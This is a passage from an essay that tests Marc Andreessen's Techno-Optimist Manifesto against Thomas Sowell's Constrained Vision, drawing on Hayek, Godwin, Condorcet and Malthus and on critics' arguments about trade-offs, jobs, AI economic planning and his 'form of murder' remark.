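Hayek is the hard case for Lyons. If disliking conservatism or having bold aims disqualified people from the Constrained Vision, it would also disqualify Hayek, who is one of Sowell's main examples of a modern constrained thinker. He ended *The Constitution of Liberty* with a postscript titled *Why I Am Not a Conservative* (Hayek, 1960). In the part that Mises Canada published as *Why I Am Not a Conservative Part 2*, he accuses conservatives of "a timid distrust of the new as such". He says they admire the free growth of institutions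 in the past but lack the courage to welcome the same undesigned change now. His own liberalism requires enough confidence to accept such change without knowing what it will bring. He also wanted "a liberal Utopia", meaning a bold programme for a free society that did not stop at what was politically possible, in a passage that Harper's reprinted in *Hayek on a Society Based on Freedom* (2007).

Caplan, in *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*, draws a different lesson from the postscript, saying that Sowell's categories blur the line Hayek had drawn between himself and European conservatives. On that view, Andreessen can place himself alongside Hayek partly because the constrained vision is such a broad category.

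Hayek was also more cautious than these quotations suggest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *On Being A Conservative*, notes that Hayek admired Burke, valued customs and tended to prefer incremental change. Hayek wrote that the case for "caution and slow process" in changing institutions and public policy was strong. Andreessen shows little of this patience in his text, although Levin, a conservative like Lyons, detects in it "a keen perception of the necessity of humility". Levin complains that Andreessen needs a fuller account of human beings, one that starts with families and communities and sees each generation as a link in a chain. This Burkean objection applies less to Hayek's liberalism than to Andreessen's, because Hayek gave custom a large part in his theory.

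Andreessen also differs from Hayek, who was willing to let undesigned change happen, in endorsing accelerationism. He defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and wants it to "ensure" that the upward spiral continues forever.

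## Whether the promises about AI contradict the appeal to limits

The most direct charge of contradiction comes from an essay in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. RealClearBooks (2023) listed it on 14 November 2023 under the title *Was Nietzsche a Techno-Optimist?* The essayist thinks many of Andreessen's points "largely ring true" and says of the Constrained Vision, "This is my view as well." But the essay finds that view "directly at odds" with the rest of the manifesto, which presents technology as a "liberatory" force on an endless upward spiral. If nobody can perfect human beings, the essayist argues, technology will always be double-edged.

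Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, made a simpler complaint in Fortune the day after the manifesto appeared. He called Andreessen's rejection of the "utopian" label implausible, chiefly because Andreessen also wants as many prices as possible to fall to zero. Meyer is using "utopian" to mean a future almost free of scarcity. Andreessen could accept that description and still keep everything he took from Sowell, so the City Journal objection is the more serious one. Set out in full, it runs:

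1. In the Constrained Vision, people can make trade-offs but never reach solutions.
2. Andreessen says that AI is a "universal problem solver" and that technology can solve every material problem.
3. He therefore denies that people have to make trade-offs, and cannot hold the Constrained Vision.

Andreessen has an answer at each step, though some of the answers are better than others.

### Solutions to what?

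When Sowell contrasts trade-offs with solutions, he usually has the problem of human selfishness in mind. A vaccine that wipes out a disease is a solution in the everyday sense, but it leaves people as selfish as before, so Smith could have welcomed one without revising *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. Sowell also warned that the contrast was only "suggestive".

Sowell does also consider limits set by nature. In Reason's extract, he discusses the political theorist Harold Laski, who took popular dissatisfaction as a sign of "serious ill in the body politic". If neither people nor nature set firm limits, Sowell reasons, then institutions, traditions or rulers must be to blame for whatever is still wrong. Godwin likewise blamed hunger on "the injurious exclusions of human institution". Andreessen often explains shortages this way. He says Americans can build Nixon's nuclear plants "anytime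 we decide we want to", and he blames bad ideas for the fact that they haven't.

Andreessen reasons the other way round about the past. He treats poverty as the normal condition, in which people lived in mud huts "waiting for nature to kill us", and thinks wealth is what needs explaining. Sowell says constrained thinkers reason this way. Andreessen therefore looks a little like Marx as Sowell describes him, with a constrained view of the past and an unconstrained view of the future. The likeness is limited, because Andreessen wants to keep markets forever and because Adam Smith also blamed bad laws for making countries poorer than they had to be. Blaming institutions for a shortage is compatible with the Constrained Vision as long as one expects the remedy to have drawbacks of its own.

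### Material problems and the birth rate

Andreessen's claim is narrower than some of his critics suggest. He holds that technology can solve every *material* problem, and he adds that technology itself creates some of them. A writer in the conservative journal The American Mind omits the limit to material problems, summarising him as holding that technology can solve every problem.

Andreessen doesn't keep to the limit, though. A few lines later he offers to invent technology for any "real world problem". He lists isolation as a problem that people solved by inventing the Internet, but many people who use the Internet every day are still lonely.

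The City Journal essayist's main example is the contraceptive pill, which the essayist calls arguably the first real "transhumanist" technology. The pill gave women control over whether and when to have children. It also separated sex from pregnancy, with effects on culture and population that modern societies are "still grappling with". Fertility is collapsing across the developed world, although no government there is forcing people to have fewer children. The essayist does not want to undo any of this and doubts that anyone could.

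This is a good example because Andreessen wants both of the things that conflict in it, technology that liberates individuals and a world of 50 billion people. He could reply that family size is not a material problem, so his claim doesn't cover it. But then he has no reason to be confident that technology will deliver the 50 billion. He expects abundance to lead to more people. Levin says this "gets the causality backward", because people build for the future when they already care about those who will live in it. Andreessen himself observes that developed societies, which have the most abundance, are losing population.

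The essayist wrongly credits Andreessen with "seeing trade-offs everywhere". Andreessen never says that, and his definition of the Constrained Vision leaves trade-offs out. The pill example is therefore a stronger objection to his use of Sowell's name than to his own definition.

### The costs Andreessen admits

Andreessen mentions costs. He writes that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits, both real and political". He also weighs a trade-off, though only in one sentence, when he says that abundance "more than offset[s]" the choices that machines take away.

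He also agrees with Milton Friedman that human wants are infinite, which is his best defence. If wants are infinite, no amount of output will satisfy them, and people will always have to choose. This would meet one of Sowell's conditions for a Constrained Vision, that resources fall short of desires. Even if every physical object became as cheap as a pencil, people would still compete for houses with a sea view and for the attention of the best teachers.

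Elsewhere, Andreessen denies that particular trade-offs exist. As Chilson notes, he rejects the supposed choice between energy and the environment, pointing to nuclear power. A believer in the Constrained Vision can also deny a particular trade-off if the evidence is good enough. The line Andreessen quotes from the designer Buckminster Fuller, that technology will eventually let people "do everything with nothing", is harder to defend because it implies that no trade-offs would remain.

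The conflict is clearest in Andreessen's claim about jobs. He relies on David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others because of opportunity cost, which is whatever a person gives up by doing one thing instead of another. Andreessen says this principle guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

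Suppose a machine can do design work worth $100 an hour or bookkeeping worth $20 an hour, and a person can do only the bookkeeping. While machines are scarce, bookkeeping takes the machine away from design, so its owner does better to pay a person up to $20 an hour to keep the books. If machine time is almost free, the owner runs a second machine instead, and the person can keep the job only by charging less than that machine costs.

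Andreessen's guarantee of jobs thus depends on machine intelligence staying scarce, while his promise of abundance depends on its becoming "too cheap to meter". Infinite wants might keep all the machines busy, and so keep them scarce, but then it would be worth charging for their time. He could still argue that people will always want some services from other people, which is a reasonable forecast about tastes, but Ricardo's theory does not guarantee it. This conflict is better evidence of inconsistency than the slogan about a universal problem solver, because Andreessen needs a trade-off in one argument and removes it in another.

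Recent prices are an example of such a trade-off. A given level of AI performance costs far less than it used to, but phones and computers cost more because AI data centres have bought so many memory chips. Andreessen had named the smartphone as something the rich and the poor both buy.

The shortage may end once manufacturers build more chip factories. Even if it doesn't, Andreessen could be wrong in his price forecasts without contradicting himself.

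### Intelligence as a human limit

Andreessen's defenders can say that he promises to remove limits on output and leaves the limits on people alone. The strongest reply is that Sowell's human limits include ignorance as well as selfishness, and Andreessen expects AI to expand intelligence itself, though he leaves selfishness in place. He expects an "intelligence takeoff" and wants to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

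Condorcet held a similar view. He admitted that human intelligence had limits and that nobody would ever know "all the facts of nature", but he thought no one could say where those limits were. He was indignant that the philosopher John Locke had "dared to set a limit to human understanding". A mathematician, he pictured progress as a curve that forever approaches a line without touching it. Andreessen goes further, saying that the growth AI brings has "no upper bound".

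Andreessen could answer that AI is a tool that could make up for ignorance without changing human nature, just as glasses correct a person's sight. This is a fair point about the brain, but Sowell places thinkers mainly by whether human limits affect their conclusions. If machines made up for ignorance so well that it no longer restricted what a society could do, ignorance would no longer affect Andreessen's conclusions, even if people's brains were no better than before.

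People also have to build the AI. Burke wrote of "a radical infirmity in all human contrivances", and Alexander Hamilton, a principal author of *The Federalist Papers*, traced the defects of institutions to "the imperfection of the Institutor, Man". Andreessen said much the same when he told Pethokoukis that technologists and the things they build are flawed. It is hard to see how flawed people could build a universal problem solver, unless "universal" only means useful for many things.

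The City Journal essayist raises a related doubt about whether people will stay in control of technology. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, who, according to the essayist, used it to mean that people are powerless before a self-perpetuating, high-tech capitalism. Andreessen reverses the meaning and writes that "all the machines work for us". The essayist thinks this does little to allay concerns about AI systems that fully surpass human abilities. Someone who believes that people are permanently limited has more reason than most to share those concerns. Andreessen replies that people "will always be the masters of technology" but gives no argument for this.

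### Could AI plan an economy?

Andreessen does not discuss whether AI could plan an economy. He says economic planning is impossible, but if AI can solve every material problem, as he also claims, it should be able to plan an economy.

Andreessen gives two reasons why central planning is "doomed to fail": the system is too complex, and the people closest to the buyer have the information. More intelligence would help with complexity. A sufficiently powerful machine could presumably work out from a trillion figures how many loaves each town needs. If complexity were the only obstacle, his case against planning would hold only until computers got good enough.

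The other obstacle is harder to overcome. Even a perfect reasoner would not know whether a family would rather have bread or potatoes after a bad harvest, because the family may not know until it sees the prices. Asking wouldn't be enough, since people have a reason to exaggerate their need for bread unless they must give something up to get it, as they do when they pay for it. This difficulty comes from selfishness as well as ignorance, and a more intelligent planner would not make people less selfish. Somebody would also have to choose the machine's goals, and would be deciding for everyone else.

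Andreessen can therefore consistently deny that AI could plan an economy, but he then has to admit that AI cannot solve the material problem of who should get which goods. He would lose little by admitting it. He describes people and machines working together in "companies and networks", and he calls the market "a form of intelligence". On this reading, AI helps millions of people with their own decisions, and "universal problem solver" is a loose name for a general-purpose tool. If he means the phrase literally, he is closer to the Saint-Simonians, whom Hayek attacked, as Farrell recounts.

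### Earlier forecasts of endless progress

Godwin and Condorcet also made large promises, and neither ruled out that people might eventually conquer death. Godwin thought that wherever people farmed, each person was born able to produce "more food than he can consume". Andreessen takes a similar idea from Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource". Malthus answered Godwin that population had outgrown its food supply long ago and that this would "forever continue". Sowell thinks nobody could state the Constrained Vision in more absolute terms than Malthus did.

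Malthus was wrong about food. The world now has roughly eight times as many people as in 1798, and they eat better, partly because of the Green Revolution that Andreessen cites. Godwin was also closer than Malthus on behaviour, since people in rich countries did choose to have fewer children, though mostly for their own reasons and not out of concern for humanity. But predicting plenty isn't enough to give someone the Unconstrained Vision. If it were, the growth in harvests would have refuted the Constrained Vision long ago. Smith expected commerce to make nations richer, and he is still considered an example of the Constrained Vision.

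Andreessen shares Godwin's idea of improvement without a known limit. He told Pethokoukis that he foresaw a better world but not a perfect one, an answer Godwin could also have given.

Godwin and Condorcet both expected progress to make people less selfish, but Andreessen does not. He assumes that people will still serve one another for money, because love "doesn't scale", even when there are 50 billion of them and goods are as cheap as pencils. For Sowell's purposes, this difference matters more than the optimism all three share.

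### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Taken alone, the first claim concerns opportunity cost. People can die because of a delay without ever learning that a cure was possible, and regulators may overlook them because nobody can name them. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* says that Andreessen had the material for a powerful argument that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation itself. Instead he went on to list "risk management" among the names that he says a campaign against technology has used.

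Andreessen refuses to weigh the deaths against anything when he calls them murder. Suppose that testing a medical AI for another year would lead to 10,000 deaths, and that without the tests there is a 2% chance of a failure that kills a million people. The tests would then save 20,000 lives on average, so the delay would be worth it. If the chance of failure were 0.5%, the tests would save only 5,000 lives, fewer than the delay would lose. These numbers are invented, but anyone who accepts trade-offs has to ask for the real ones. Andreessen condemns the delay in both cases before seeing them. Meyer asks about the lives he leaves out, those "that AI could just as theoretically end".

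Burke called prudence "the first of all virtues" and said that nothing was good except "in proportion, and with reference". Godwin placed little value on prudence, but even he classed unintended harm as negligence. Andreessen is harsher than both when he calls a cautious regulator a murderer, and this is where he departs furthest from the Constrained Vision.

Levin calls the manifesto's line about murder "embarrassing moral imbecility", which he says utopian extremism often leads to. But he finds the manifesto "(mostly) resistant to utopian temptations" and treats the line as a lapse from Andreessen's usual tone. Levin thinks that caring for the next generation sometimes, though rarely, requires slowing technology down.

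He is right that most of the manifesto is not like this, but the line is not an isolated one. Andreessen also calls the Precautionary Principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for enormous suffering, without mentioning any harm that caution might have prevented. Axios offers the milder reading that he put terms such as "risk management" in quotation marks because he thinks people have taken reasonable ideas too far. It also notes that his firm has a written code of ethics and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. He seems willing to accept some caution, at least in business.

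Pethokoukis accepts Andreessen's denial with fewer reservations. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, an essay in his newsletter *Faster, Please!*, he writes that the better world both men hope for "isn't some Utopian project". He calls his own outlook "Up Wing" and defines it as "accelerating past limits", in contrast to a "Down Wing" outlook that accepts them. The limits he discusses are mostly on growth, and he doesn't predict that people will become unselfish, so his outlook is less opposed to Sowell's than it sounds. He also says that Up Wingers favour "calculated risk-taking". A person who calculates risks will sometimes find that a delay is worthwhile, which Andreessen's remark about murder doesn't allow for.
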